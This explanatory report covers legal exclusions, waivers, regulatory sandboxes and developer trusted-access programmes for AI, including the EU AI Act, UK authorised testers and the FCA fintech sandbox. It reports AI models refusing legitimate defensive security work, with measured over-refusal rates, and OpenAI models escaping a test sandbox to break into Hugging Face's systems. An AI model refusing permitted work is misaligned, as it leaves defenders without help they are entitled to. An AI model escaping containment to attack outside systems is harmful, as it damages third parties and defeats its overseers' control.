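# Exemptions, waivers and regulatory sandboxes for less-restricted AI systems

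## What it means to exempt an AI system from a safety requirement

An exception to an AI safety requirement is permission to develop, test, sell or use an AI system without meeting a rule that would otherwise apply. The rule may be a law. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as software that filters job applicants, to show before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Act calls this procedure conformity assessment. The rule may also be a developer's rule for its own product, as when a company trains a chatbot to refuse questions about making weapons. Legislatures write some exceptions into statutes, and authorities grant others case by case. AI developers also grant them by giving selected customers a version of a model that refuses less. Whoever gives the exception is the grantor, and whoever receives it is the holder.

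A security incident from the summer of 2026 shows why anyone would want an exemption. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its production systems. Its security team wanted to use a language model to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit payloads (the code that takes advantage of a flaw). The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download), on the company's own machines. Fortune (2026) later named the first models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

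Fortune also reported that OpenAI's models had driven the attack. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, an essay for Cisco's Talos security group, writes that they escaped during a test for which OpenAI had deliberately removed their guardrails. Hugging Face, which suffered the damage, then encountered safeguards on hosted models while cleaning up. It advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure, but did not conclude that hosted models should drop their protections.

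### Dual use and the cost of one rule for everyone

Security work is dual-use, meaning the same capability can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might send that request to fix the flaws and a thief might send it to exploit them, so a filter that checks only the wording cannot tell the two apart.

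*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse to help people defend computer systems. It used 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, 34.3% of those about malware analysis and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack. These figures count vague answers as refusals, and they are out of date because the models are from 2024.

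A more lasting finding is that models more often refused users who said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of the rest. To test whether this was only because students mentioned their authority when asking for something sensitive, the researchers reworded refused requests to leave out the claim, and the refusal rate on those tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be chance, since a model that refuses once will not always refuse again. Still, the researchers plausibly suggest that models learn to distrust the phrase because attackers also claim to be security researchers. Anyone can type a false claim of authority, so an exception for defenders needs some proof from outside the conversation.

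Whether an AI system should refuse a given kind of request depends on the average result across everyone who sends it. Write *p* for the share of these requests that are hostile, *H* for the harm of helping one attacker and *B* for the benefit of helping one defender. Refusing everybody is the better policy when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*. If one request in 1,000 is hostile, *H* must exceed 999 times *B* for refusal to be better. If a vetting process admits a group in which only one request in 100,000 is hostile, *H* must exceed 99,999 times *B* for that group. These figures are invented, but they show how a successful exemption changes who sends the requests without changing the requests themselves.

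People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about *H*. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues for a high value because AI gives people abilities without the training that used to come with them. Its example is that any doctor knows how to poison someone, but few do, because the long training that gives them the skill also gives them a code of ethics. Bianco puts *H* much lower, at least for capable attackers, because they can pick an open-weight model that does not refuse, and he argues that refusals now slow almost no one but defenders.

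Bianco writes for a security vendor, and his argument depends on his claim that open-weight models have nearly caught up. The Hugging Face case supports that claim for one task, since GLM-5.2 did the forensic work. But reading an attack log is different from planning an attack, and his point has little bearing on the unskilled outsider whom Schneier on Security describes.

Better general rules and tests reduce the number of mistaken refusals, but they cannot fully replace exemptions because they cannot distinguish between two people who send the same request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging each request on five properties: how much it contributes to an attack, how risky that attack would be, how much it helps defence, how often legitimate users ask for it, and how technically complex it is. This would surely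 work better than reacting to alarming vocabulary. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would get the top score if only refusals counted.

### Law and the developer's own safeguards

Both the state and the developer can limit a user's access to a model's full abilities. The state can forbid a sale, require an assessment or punish a use, and the developer can apply several kinds of safeguards.

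Refusal training teaches the model to turn down certain requests, such as help with stealing passwords. Filters, often called classifiers, are separate programs that check the model's inputs or outputs and stop anything that looks dangerous. A filter can also divert a request instead of blocking it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes certain questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a less capable model. Monitoring looks for suspicious patterns in how people use a service, and account bans cut off those who break its rules.

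Filters, monitoring and bans run on the developer's servers, so they do not apply to a model that people download. Refusal training remains in the downloaded model, but a user with the files can train it away. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) therefore describes AI as dual use on two levels. People can misuse a system directly, and they can also modify a system built only for good purposes to serve bad ones. Limits on use work only if the developer also controls modification and copying.

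A legal waiver does not remove a developer's own filters. On 12 June 2026, the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The models returned the next day with more filtering than before because, CyberScoop reported, Anthropic had agreed with the Commerce Department to add guardrails and classifiers. A user with a legitimate reason to ask about malware still had to get past the company's filters.

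A developer's permission does not waive the law either. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved security teams models that refuse less, but under its terms, approval does not authorise activity on systems that the user neither owns nor has explicit permission to test. A tester who uses an approved account to break into a stranger's network cannot use the approval as a defence. The law can also limit a developer's power to grant exemptions. If a government makes filters a condition of release, a developer may need official consent before it switches them off for a favoured customer.

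### Five kinds of exception

An exclusion is written into the law and applies to a class of activity without anyone having to request it. The AI Act, for example, does not cover AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

A waiver is a decision by an authority to suspend or modify a named rule for a named applicant, usually for a fixed time. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, gives an example from disaster relief. After the president declares a major disaster, an agency that runs an assistance programme may waive its administrative conditions if state or local authorities ask. ACUS's *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) uses "waiver" when Congress has expressly given an agency the power to waive a rule and "exemption" when that power is only implied, but notes that agencies use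 both words in various ways.

Derogation is the EU's term for an authorised departure from a rule. Under the AI Act, a national authority may temporarily allow the use of a high-risk system before its conformity assessment is finished if there are exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life.

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which selected firms test a product under a regulator's supervision. (Engineers also use "sandbox" for an isolated computing environment, the kind OpenAI's model escaped from.) The AI Act's definition, quoted in Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, requires a competent authority, an agreed plan and a limited time, but does not mention relaxing any rule. Ahern's *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists the inability to relax legal rules among the reasons firms may avoid the EU's version,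 and notes that financial regulators disagree about whether a sandbox should relax them at all. In 2015, before its own sandbox opened, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gave the example of a firm offering automated financial advice to a limited number of consumers, with human advisers reviewing the advice before any transaction goes through.

Trusted access is a programme through which a developer gives vetted users a less-restricted model. Daybreak is one example. Another is in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, but only members of Anthropic's trusted access programmes could use Mythos. Version 5.2 has since replaced both.

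| Exception | Who grants it | What it lifts | Application needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | The legislature, in the text of the law | All or part of the law, for a class of activity | No |
| Waiver | An authority with power to do so | A named rule, for a named applicant | Usually |
| Derogation | In the EU, usually a national authority | A legal step, such as assessment before use | Yes, though in urgent cases the police may apply afterwards |
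| Regulatory sandbox | A regulator | Sometimes a rule; in the EU's AI sandboxes, none | Yes |
| Trusted access | The developer | Some of the developer's own safeguards | Yes, or an invitation |

### Where the ideas come from

Regulatory sandboxes began in finance, with an idea borrowed from medicine. The Government Office for Science's *FinTech Futures* (2015), a report by Britain's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, proposed that financial firms test new products as drug companies do in clinical trials. Real customers would take part, subject to ethical approval, an agreed protocol, provisional licensing and close oversight by the regulator. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first such sandbox in 2016.

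Trusted access is a form of structured access, a term Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford, introduced in 2022 for letting people use a model through a controlled channel without giving them the model itself. AI researchers had been debating which parts of their work to publish, but Shevlane thought this was the wrong question for dual-use software, because no level of disclosure can limit users to beneficial uses. His example was DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the final piece of code it needed to produce text, because they feared offensive output. Users couldn't generate text with the release alone, but those who found substitute code online had the full chatbot.

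A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can control its use more precisely. It can build limits into the software, or leave the software unchanged and vet its users, much as DNA synthesis laboratories screen their orders. OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users accessed over the internet, was an early example.

### Five questions to ask of any exception

These mechanisms differ too much for a general verdict on "exemptions" to mean much, but the same five questions apply to each: who grants it, which rules it lifts, what replaces them, who bears the harm if something goes wrong, and how it ends.

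Who grants an exemption matters because an exemption favours some parties over others. ACUS warns that waiving a rule for only some parties can create actual or apparent bias, and reminds agencies that they may not grant waivers arbitrarily. A private company, by contrast, is mostly free to choose its customers. Shevlane considered the objection that structured access would concentrate power in technology companies, and replied that developers could pass decisions about access to other bodies or that governments could regulate the developers.

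An exception often lifts fewer restrictions than its name suggests. Approval for Daybreak leaves some safeguards in place, and refusals are reduced only when an administrator enables the option and the user turns it on for a request. Another safeguard should also replace whatever is lifted. ACUS suggests that agencies let applicants show how they will achieve the rule's purpose by other means, and the human advisers in the FCA's example are one such means. Developers usually substitute information about the customer. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* asks applicants for extra identification and details of their professional use, but acknowledges that these checks will not prevent all misuse.

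An exemption may harm someone who never agreed to it. A patient in a clinical trial has normally consented to the risk. But when OpenAI removed a model's guardrails for a test, Hugging Face, which had neither granted nor received the exemption, had to rebuild its servers and replace its credentials.

ACUS asks agencies to announce how long each waiver lasts, even if it is indefinite, and to consider rewriting any rule they repeatedly waive in the same way. How an exemption for an AI model ends also depends on how the holder received the model. A developer can withdraw access to a model on its own servers at any time, but it cannot recall files that a user has already downloaded and perhaps passed on.

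## Exclusions written into the law for research, safety testing and defence

A developer decides for itself whether its system is excluded, and if it concludes that it is, it carries on without applying for permission or following the rest of the law. No official confirms the decision, and usually none hears of it. An authority or a court investigates only if prompted, for example by a complaint or an accident. If it then disagrees, the developer has been breaking the law from the start and has no official document to rely on. Under the AI Act, a large company's fine for a prohibited practice can reach €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

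### Four exclusions in the EU AI Act

Article 2 of the EU AI Act, which defines what the law covers, contains four relevant exclusions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, left all four unchanged.

| Article | What it excludes | A case inside | A case outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(3) | Systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | An army uses software to recognise enemy vehicles | A police force uses the same software to track suspects' cars |
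| 2(6) | Systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development | A university trains a small language model to study how such models learn, and uses it for nothing else | Scientists use a commercial chatbot to analyse their data |
| 2(8) | Research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service | A company tests an unreleased hiring tool on invented applications | The company tries the tool on real applicants |
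| 2(12) | Systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties | A programmer gives away a spam filter | A programmer gives away software that ranks job applicants |

The defence exclusion exists because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. It covers private contractors as well as armies, because it depends on the system's purpose, which must be exclusively military or related to national security. A company that sells one product to both soldiers and police must make it comply with the Act, although the soldiers' own use is still excluded. If a police force borrows a system built only for the army, the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) make the police responsible for compliance.

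*Recital 25 No application to scientific research and development*, on ai-act-law.eu, bases the research exclusion on respect for the freedom of science. The second half of the recital, on the AI Act Explorer website, adds that any other AI system used in research remains subject to the Act, so a commercial chatbot is still covered when a laboratory subscribes to it.

The Act does not define "scientific research and development", so it is harder to say what counts. An AI company that trains a model to help design its next model could plausibly claim to be doing it. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025), who works at the AI safety testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that this claim would usually fail, noting that recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research separately. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific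 research means work in controlled conditions on less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, a contained experiment on a model would count as scientific research, but using the model throughout a company to build its next product would not.

The analogy has no legal force, and a tonne has no obvious equivalent in computing. Pistillo acknowledges that a company could also reply with a different analogy. Under EU data protection law, scientific research should be interpreted broadly, to include privately funded research and technological development. Still, the narrow reading fits the AI Act better, because Recital 25's separate rule for product-oriented research would be largely redundant if the research exclusion already covered it.

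Product-oriented work can rely on Article 2(8) instead, but only until the developer places the system on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion never covers trials in real-world conditions, which have their own rules. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the developer's own use. Pistillo therefore argues that the exclusion ends when a company begins to use a new model internally, even if it has not released the model. GPT-4, for example, was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release.

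The main objection to this argument is that the Act covers general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks, like those behind chatbots) only when a developer places them on the market, which doesn't happen if the model is kept in-house. Pistillo replies with recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model can do little useful work without such a system, so if Pistillo is right, few in-house models in use would fall outside the Act.

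The open-source exclusion removes very few duties. It does not apply to prohibited systems, high-risk systems, or those with transparency duties, such as chatbots that must tell people they are talking to a machine. The remaining systems, such as spam filters, already had almost no duties under the Act. The exclusion also covers only systems, so developers of open-source general-purpose models rely on a separate, partial exemption from paperwork, which they lose if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

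All four exclusions also exempt developers from fewer requirements now than they eventually will, because the 2026 amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. These will apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Testing for material that is a crime to make

The same amendments banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces the ban to the Council, where national governments negotiate, because the European Commission's original proposal did not include it.

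A company may not sell such a system or put it into service if it is intended to produce the material. The ban also applies if the material is a foreseeable and repeatable result that users can obtain without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

A developer therefore has to know whether its safeguards work. Under Recital 12 of the amending regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of producing the material. The natural way to demonstrate this is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system with the prompts and tricks an offender would use. But if an attack succeeds, the testers have made child abuse imagery, which is a crime. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity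 that finds such material online and has it taken down, reported in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that testers in Britain faced the same problem, because they risked committing an offence if they inadvertently produced criminal images.

The EU lifts the ban where a "without right" defence applies under national law. The phrase comes from a 2011 directive that requires member states to punish offences involving child abuse material when someone commits them "without right". Each country can therefore recognise a right for some people, such as police officers who handle the images as evidence. Recital 13 of the amending regulation lists red-teaming and evaluation among the legitimate activities, if their purpose is to assess whether the system complies with the ban.

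Recital 13 does not create a defence where national law has none. The exception in the Act's binding articles depends on national law, and Pistillo cites judgments from the EU's Court of Justice for the rule that a recital cannot override the articles. In a member state without a suitable defence, a red-teamer who produces the material commits a national crime and may also breach the AI Act.

As worded, Article 2(8) takes testing before release out of the AI Act altogether, including the new ban, but it has no effect on national criminal law. It also does not cover testing after release, when offenders start to find new ways around the safeguards. Developers in a country that bans generating abuse images even for testing could still search their training data for such images. They could also test whether a filter rejects a written prompt before it reaches the image generator, but they would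 not learn what the generator produces when the filter fails. A large company could perhaps move its red-teaming to a country that permits it, but a university laboratory probably could not.

### Britain's authorised testers

Britain has chosen to name the people who may test whether an AI system can produce child abuse material, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who have not consented. The Home Office minister David Hanson explained to the opposition, in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they run such tests.

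Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. They could test whether someone built a tool to create prohibited material, and whether an ordinary tool can be made to create it. The defence can cover a long list of offences, including possession of written advice on abusing children. That matters for chatbots because Hanson's letter says testers should be able to look for advice on grooming techniques.

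The government expects to authorise AI developers and charities. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names the Internet Watch Foundation as an example and says a group of experts will help design safeguards against leaks and protect the researchers' wellbeing. The Act leaves the conditions of authorisation to the regulations or to the Secretary of State. The regulations may let the Secretary of State suspend or withdraw an authorisation and charge fees. They may also allow testers who break the conditions to be prosecuted and fined.

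Parliament must approve the regulations but will not vote on individual testers. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* calls the choice of testers "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". It adds that the details are left out of the Act partly because AI changes quickly and a delay in authorising new testers could leave a gap in protection.

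The scheme is not yet working. Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to make regulations, and they do not appear to have made any. The Act also creates an offence of making or possessing an AI tool designed to produce child abuse images, but this had not come into force by August 2026. The older offences of making and possessing the images still apply, so testers face the same legal risk that prompted the reform.

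The Act gives public bodies more protection. The intelligence services and Ofcom, the communications regulator, have a statutory defence to the new offence and need no authorisation. Anyone else may try to prove that they acted to prevent or investigate crime. This works like an exclusion because testers decide for themselves that it applies, but a criminal court would decide whether they were right. Few companies would ask their employees to take that risk, and authorisation is valuable mainly because it settles the question beforehand.

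### University exemptions in American state law

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes safety duties on developers of the most powerful AI models. The official text, in the New York State Senate's *Exceptions*, exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York, but only "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. The exemption does not cover universities in other states, non-profit laboratories or independent researchers. A New York university that ran a commercial chatbot would have to follow the law for that activity. A second exemption, for the state's Empire AI computing consortium, is not limited to research.

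The exemption may rarely matter because the law's threshold is so high. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million. Hardly any university could afford a training run of that size. But the count includes the original training as well as later modifications, so a university that downloaded a very large model and adapted it might arguably cross the threshold with little computing of its own. New York's biggest universities also have revenues well above $500 million, so they would meet the revenue test.

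California's comparable law, SB 53, has no broad explicit exemption for universities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Academics there are exempt only if they fall below the computing threshold. For most of them the result is the same as in New York, which suggests that a well-chosen threshold can protect small-scale research without a legal definition of research.

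### Where exclusions fail

Research systems can gradually come into ordinary use. Suppose a teaching hospital trains a model to find tumours in old scans as an experiment. The results are good, and doctors begin to consult the model's output for current patients. Research is then no longer the sole purpose, so the exclusion no longer applies. But the software hasn't changed, no one has to report the new use, and the researchers who built the model may not know about it.

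Drift can also happen when a model changes hands. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* summarises an earlier version of New York's bill. In that version, the university exemption was followed by a rule that a company acquiring full rights to a model would have taken on the developer's duties. The statute's exceptions section has no such rule, so it is less clear who is responsible when a university passes a model to a start-up.

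A test can accidentally affect systems outside the laboratory, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. If a developer in the EU ran a similar test on an unreleased model, Article 2(8) would probably still exclude it from the Act, because the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory and this developer would have meant to keep the model inside. The victim would have to rely on other law, such as negligence. Pistillo points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models limits this freedom by requiring companies that sign it to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. That requirement could cover a dangerous test by a leading company, but not one by a smaller company whose models fall below the level of systemic risk.

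Defence systems have the same weakness, and outsiders are less likely to discover it. A military system used for policing must comply with the Act, but the ministry that lends it to the police also controls the information about it. Because the Act does not define "national security", a government could describe a surveillance system as a security tool and keep the details secret, and the AI regulator might never learn enough to object.

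Exclusions leave no record, which makes all of these problems worse. The Administrative Conference advises US agencies to announce the waivers they grant, but an exclusion produces nothing to announce. The AI Act is inconsistent about when companies must keep records. If a company sells a type of hiring tool that the Act lists as high-risk, but concludes that its version poses no significant risk, it must document its reasoning and enter the tool in a public database. The European Union's 2026 amendments simplified this procedure but kept both requirements. A company that concludes that the Act does not apply to its system at all need do neither. As a result, no one can count how many developers rely on the exclusions, or check whether excluded systems cause more harm than others.

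### The case for keeping them

Under an exclusion, a doctoral student can start an experiment without applying for approval, and the state does not need an office to review applications. The great majority of research endangers nobody, and for that research the burden of any approval procedure would outweigh its benefits.

Exclusions written into the law also keep officials from choosing among researchers. An authority that approves each project may favour famous institutions, or refuse work that could embarrass the government or a large employer. In Britain's scheme, a minister will decide who may test AI products for abuse material, and those allowed will probably include the companies that make the products. An academic who wants to test them independently will need the same minister's permission.

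Approval also takes time. Ministers announced the British scheme in November 2025, but the power to set it up took effect only at the end of June 2026, and no tester appears to have an authorisation yet. The Internet Watch Foundation reported more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (*IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*, 2026). The delay left willing developers unable to check their own products, though testing alone would not have prevented these images, since offenders can use models whose developers do no testing.

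Requiring notice but not approval would create the missing record with little extra work. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, already does this. A company doing product-oriented research can skip registration for five years if it notifies the European Chemicals Agency, while small-scale laboratory work needs no notice. A similar rule for AI could exempt most research and require a short notice when a research system begins to affect people outside the laboratory. It would not work for secret military systems, which would need a supervisor with security clearance.

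Notice alone would also be too weak for testing that involves child abuse material, because an offender could send in the form and then claim to be a tester, and the harm from one false claim is severe. Authorising testers by name is worth the delay in this case, provided that permission is open to independent researchers as well as to the companies whose products they want to test.

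## Britain's financial sandbox and the evidence on whether sandboxes work

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how banks, insurers and payment companies treat their customers, has run a sandbox since 2016, longer than any other regulator. Other regulators have since opened 72 more for financial technology ("fintech") in nearly 60 jurisdictions, according to World Bank data in PYMNTS's *Inside the UK's Regulatory Sandbox*. The British government now cites the FCA's results as a reason to build a sandbox for AI.

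### How a firm enters, tests and leaves

According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, a firm must submit a testing plan and show that its product is in scope, genuinely new, beneficial to consumers and ready to test, and that the firm needs support. The last criterion works against large companies. Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, already having a dedicated supervisor or a well-staffed compliance department counts against a firm, but it counts in the firm's favour if full authorisation would be too costly or difficult for a short test.

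A firm in the FCA's sandbox must still be authorised or registered before it carries out a regulated activity. The FCA tells applicants that the sandbox is "not regulatory exempt". A new firm can obtain a restricted authorisation, which would allow it only to test products under the original plan described in Financial Reporter's *FCA reveals plans for 'regulatory sandbox'*. The FCA also sets safeguards for each test. For example, it might limit a start-up with a new payment app to 500 customers for six months.

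The FCA can also give the firm individual guidance on how the rules apply to its test. If one of the FCA's own rules is too difficult to meet, the FCA may waive or modify it, but it cannot waive national or international law. Where neither guidance nor a waiver is possible, the FCA can issue a "no enforcement action" letter, in which it promises not to discipline the firm over the test. The letter expires with the test and does not limit the firm's liability to consumers, so a customer who loses money through the payment app can still claim it back.

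| Tool | What it does | Does it relax a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted authorisation | Licenses the firm for the test only | No, though it is easier to get than a full licence |
| Customer limit | Caps the number of people exposed | No, it adds a restriction |
| Individual guidance | Explains how the rules apply to the test | No |
| Waiver or modification | Lifts or changes a rule for the test | Yes, but only the FCA's own rules |
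| No-enforcement letter | Rules out FCA discipline during the test | The rule stays, but the FCA will not punish a breach |

These concessions end when the test ends. A firm with a restricted authorisation needs the restrictions removed before it can serve the general public, and a firm with a waiver must start complying with the rule unless the FCA extends the waiver or changes the rule.

The FCA therefore mostly offers supervision and advice, which many firms found hard to obtain. The accountancy firm Deloitte and the industry body Innovate Finance surveyed current and former participants two years after the launch, and a majority called the authorisation process daunting, according to Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox?* This is awkward because the scheme favours applicants without compliance staff.

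### What the funding studies found

The best-known evaluation, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering the FCA's sandbox, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. Firms in the sandbox were also more likely to survive and filed more patents.

The method relies on the fact that firms entered at different times. In its early years the FCA admitted firms in groups, and it moved to year-round applications only later, as King reported in *FCA opens up regulatory sandbox*. Researchers can therefore compare the change in a firm's funding after entry with the change over the same months at firms that had not entered. Suppose entrants' average funding rises from £1 million to £1.38 million while other firms' rises from £1 million to £1.2 million. The general boom explains the rise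 to £1.2 million, and the remaining 15% is the estimated effect of the sandbox. (These amounts are invented.)

The sandbox may also help firms that never enter it. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, used data on participants in the British scheme and found evidence that it benefited non-participants. If outsiders benefit, comparing them with entrants will understate the sandbox's total effect. Goo and Heo (2020), in a cross-country study in the *Journal of Open Innovation*, found that venture investment in fintech grew where governments adopted sandboxes. This is weaker evidence, because governments that open sandboxes are often trying to attract fintech firms in other ways at the same time.

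None of this shows that sandboxes increase competition. An earlier version of the British study, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), lists competition among fintech's promised benefits, but capital raised is a poor measure of it. A sandbox could help an admitted start-up compete with the big banks but also give it an advantage over an equally good start-up that the regulator turned away. Sandboxes also take up a good deal of regulators' staff time, as the World Bank warned in its 2020 review, *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes*. A regulator with few experts may have to take them away from supervising firms outside the sandbox.

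### Why more investment does not mean less harm

The FCA picks firms that are ready to test and have something new to offer, and investors look for the same qualities. Comparing early entrants with later ones removes only part of this bias. The FCA chose both groups, but a firm may apply just when it is about to grow and would have raised money anyway.

Admission also sends investors a signal. VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*, a summary by the economists who ran the British study, explains that fintech firms struggle to raise capital partly because regulation is uncertain and investors know much less about a new product than its founders do. An investor who hears that the FCA has admitted a firm may conclude that the product is probably legal and worth backing, even though the FCA tells applicants that it cannot endorse their business proposition. The 15% could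 therefore come from better products, lower legal costs or the FCA's reputation.

Even a perfect estimate of the sandbox's effect on funding would not show whether customers were safer, because a lender that charges ruinous interest may still raise a lot of capital and survive for decades.

A study of harm would have to record customers' financial losses, wrongful refusals, fraud, complaints and compensation paid. It would need the same records for similar products outside the sandbox. Firms that the FCA narrowly rejected but that launched anyway would make a good comparison group. The researchers would also have to follow customers for years after the test, since the harm from a bad pension recommendation may not show until retirement. They would have to include firms that collapsed, because those firms' customers are among the most likely to have lost money. For AI products, they would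 also need to count people harmed by a product they never used.

The customer limit that protects people during a sandbox test also prevents the regulator from learning much about rare harms. Suppose 500 customers try a product and none suffers a serious loss. If each customer independently had a 0.6% chance of such a loss, the probability of seeing none would still be about 5%, or (1 − 0.006)⁵⁰⁰. By the usual statistical standard, the test therefore cannot rule out a rate of six serious losses per 1,000 customers, which would mean 6,000 victims if a million people later signed up.

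### The risk-washing objection

Some critics think the main problem with sandboxes is the signal to investors. Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska (2022), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, call this "riskwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, because the regulator's involvement makes a product look less risky even though the risk may not have fallen. Customers are less able than investors to recognise this because they rarely know what the regulator checked.

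In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2019), the American law professor Hilary Allen warned that regulators competing to attract innovative firms could weaken consumer protection and overlook risks to financial stability. A regulator that has selected a firm, advised it and announced its admission also has a reason to want it to succeed, and may be embarrassed to stop the test.

Supporters reply that the firms would often launch anyway, and that it is better to build safeguards into a product before it reaches a mass market than to discover its faults afterwards. They also value what regulators learn. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) sees the sandboxes in a European Commission proposal for the member states as a way to simplify regulation from the bottom up, with practical tests showing which rules need to change. Utah has a similar aim in letting companies test AI under customised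 oversight, as Banta (2026) reported in *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*.

These replies work fairly well for the FCA's scheme, which lifts few rules, leaves customers' claims intact and does not endorse anyone. Still, supporters advertise the effect that critics complain of. The Global Entrepreneurship Network's *FCA Regulatory sandbox* lists greater credibility with investors and customers among the advantages of live testing. Advertising this credibility would be harmless if regulators published what they had tested and found, including the failures, so that outsiders could judge whether it was deserved.

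### What carries over to AI

A customer limit works for a payment app because it limits the total loss. If 500 customers can each keep at most £1,000 in the app, they cannot lose more than £500,000 in total, and the firm can set that sum aside in advance. The regulator knows who the customers are and can prevent further losses by stopping the app.

Now suppose the product is an AI model that finds flaws in software, with the same limit of 500 users. One dishonest user could attack thousands of organisations that have never heard of the test. The user could also publish the attack code, which others could keep using after the regulator had closed the account. A promise to preserve customers' legal rights gives the victims little, because they have no contract with the developer and may never discover which model was involved. Limiting the number of users reduces the chance that one of them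 is dishonest, but not the damage that a dishonest user could do.

The financial model suits AI products better when the people at risk are known and mistakes come to light quickly. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs a sandbox for medical software called the AI Airlock. One product in its second phase is TORTUS, which listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes. A clinician reviews such notes before they enter the patient's record and may catch errors, and the number of clinics in a trial limits how many patients are exposed.

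Another problem is that developers keep changing medical AI. A trial of one version is weaker evidence about the next, particularly if the developer has retrained the underlying model. The Airlock is examining how often developers should be able to update their products without going through the bureaucracy again. *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) describes another sandbox, which the MHRA announced in November 2026 to explore how to evaluate safety measures in digital mental health products. It might produce some of the evidence on harm that the financial studies lack.

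### The AI Growth Lab

In October 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed a sandbox with much stronger powers than the FCA's. Its AI Growth Lab could suspend or modify legal requirements for AI products in any part of the economy. Under DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), Parliament would pass an Act that lets ministers create individual sandboxes through secondary legislation. Each participating firm would receive a licence with its own safeguards, monitoring and restrictions, and the Lab could end a pilot at any time. DSIT asked whether central government or a lead regulator should run the sandboxes.

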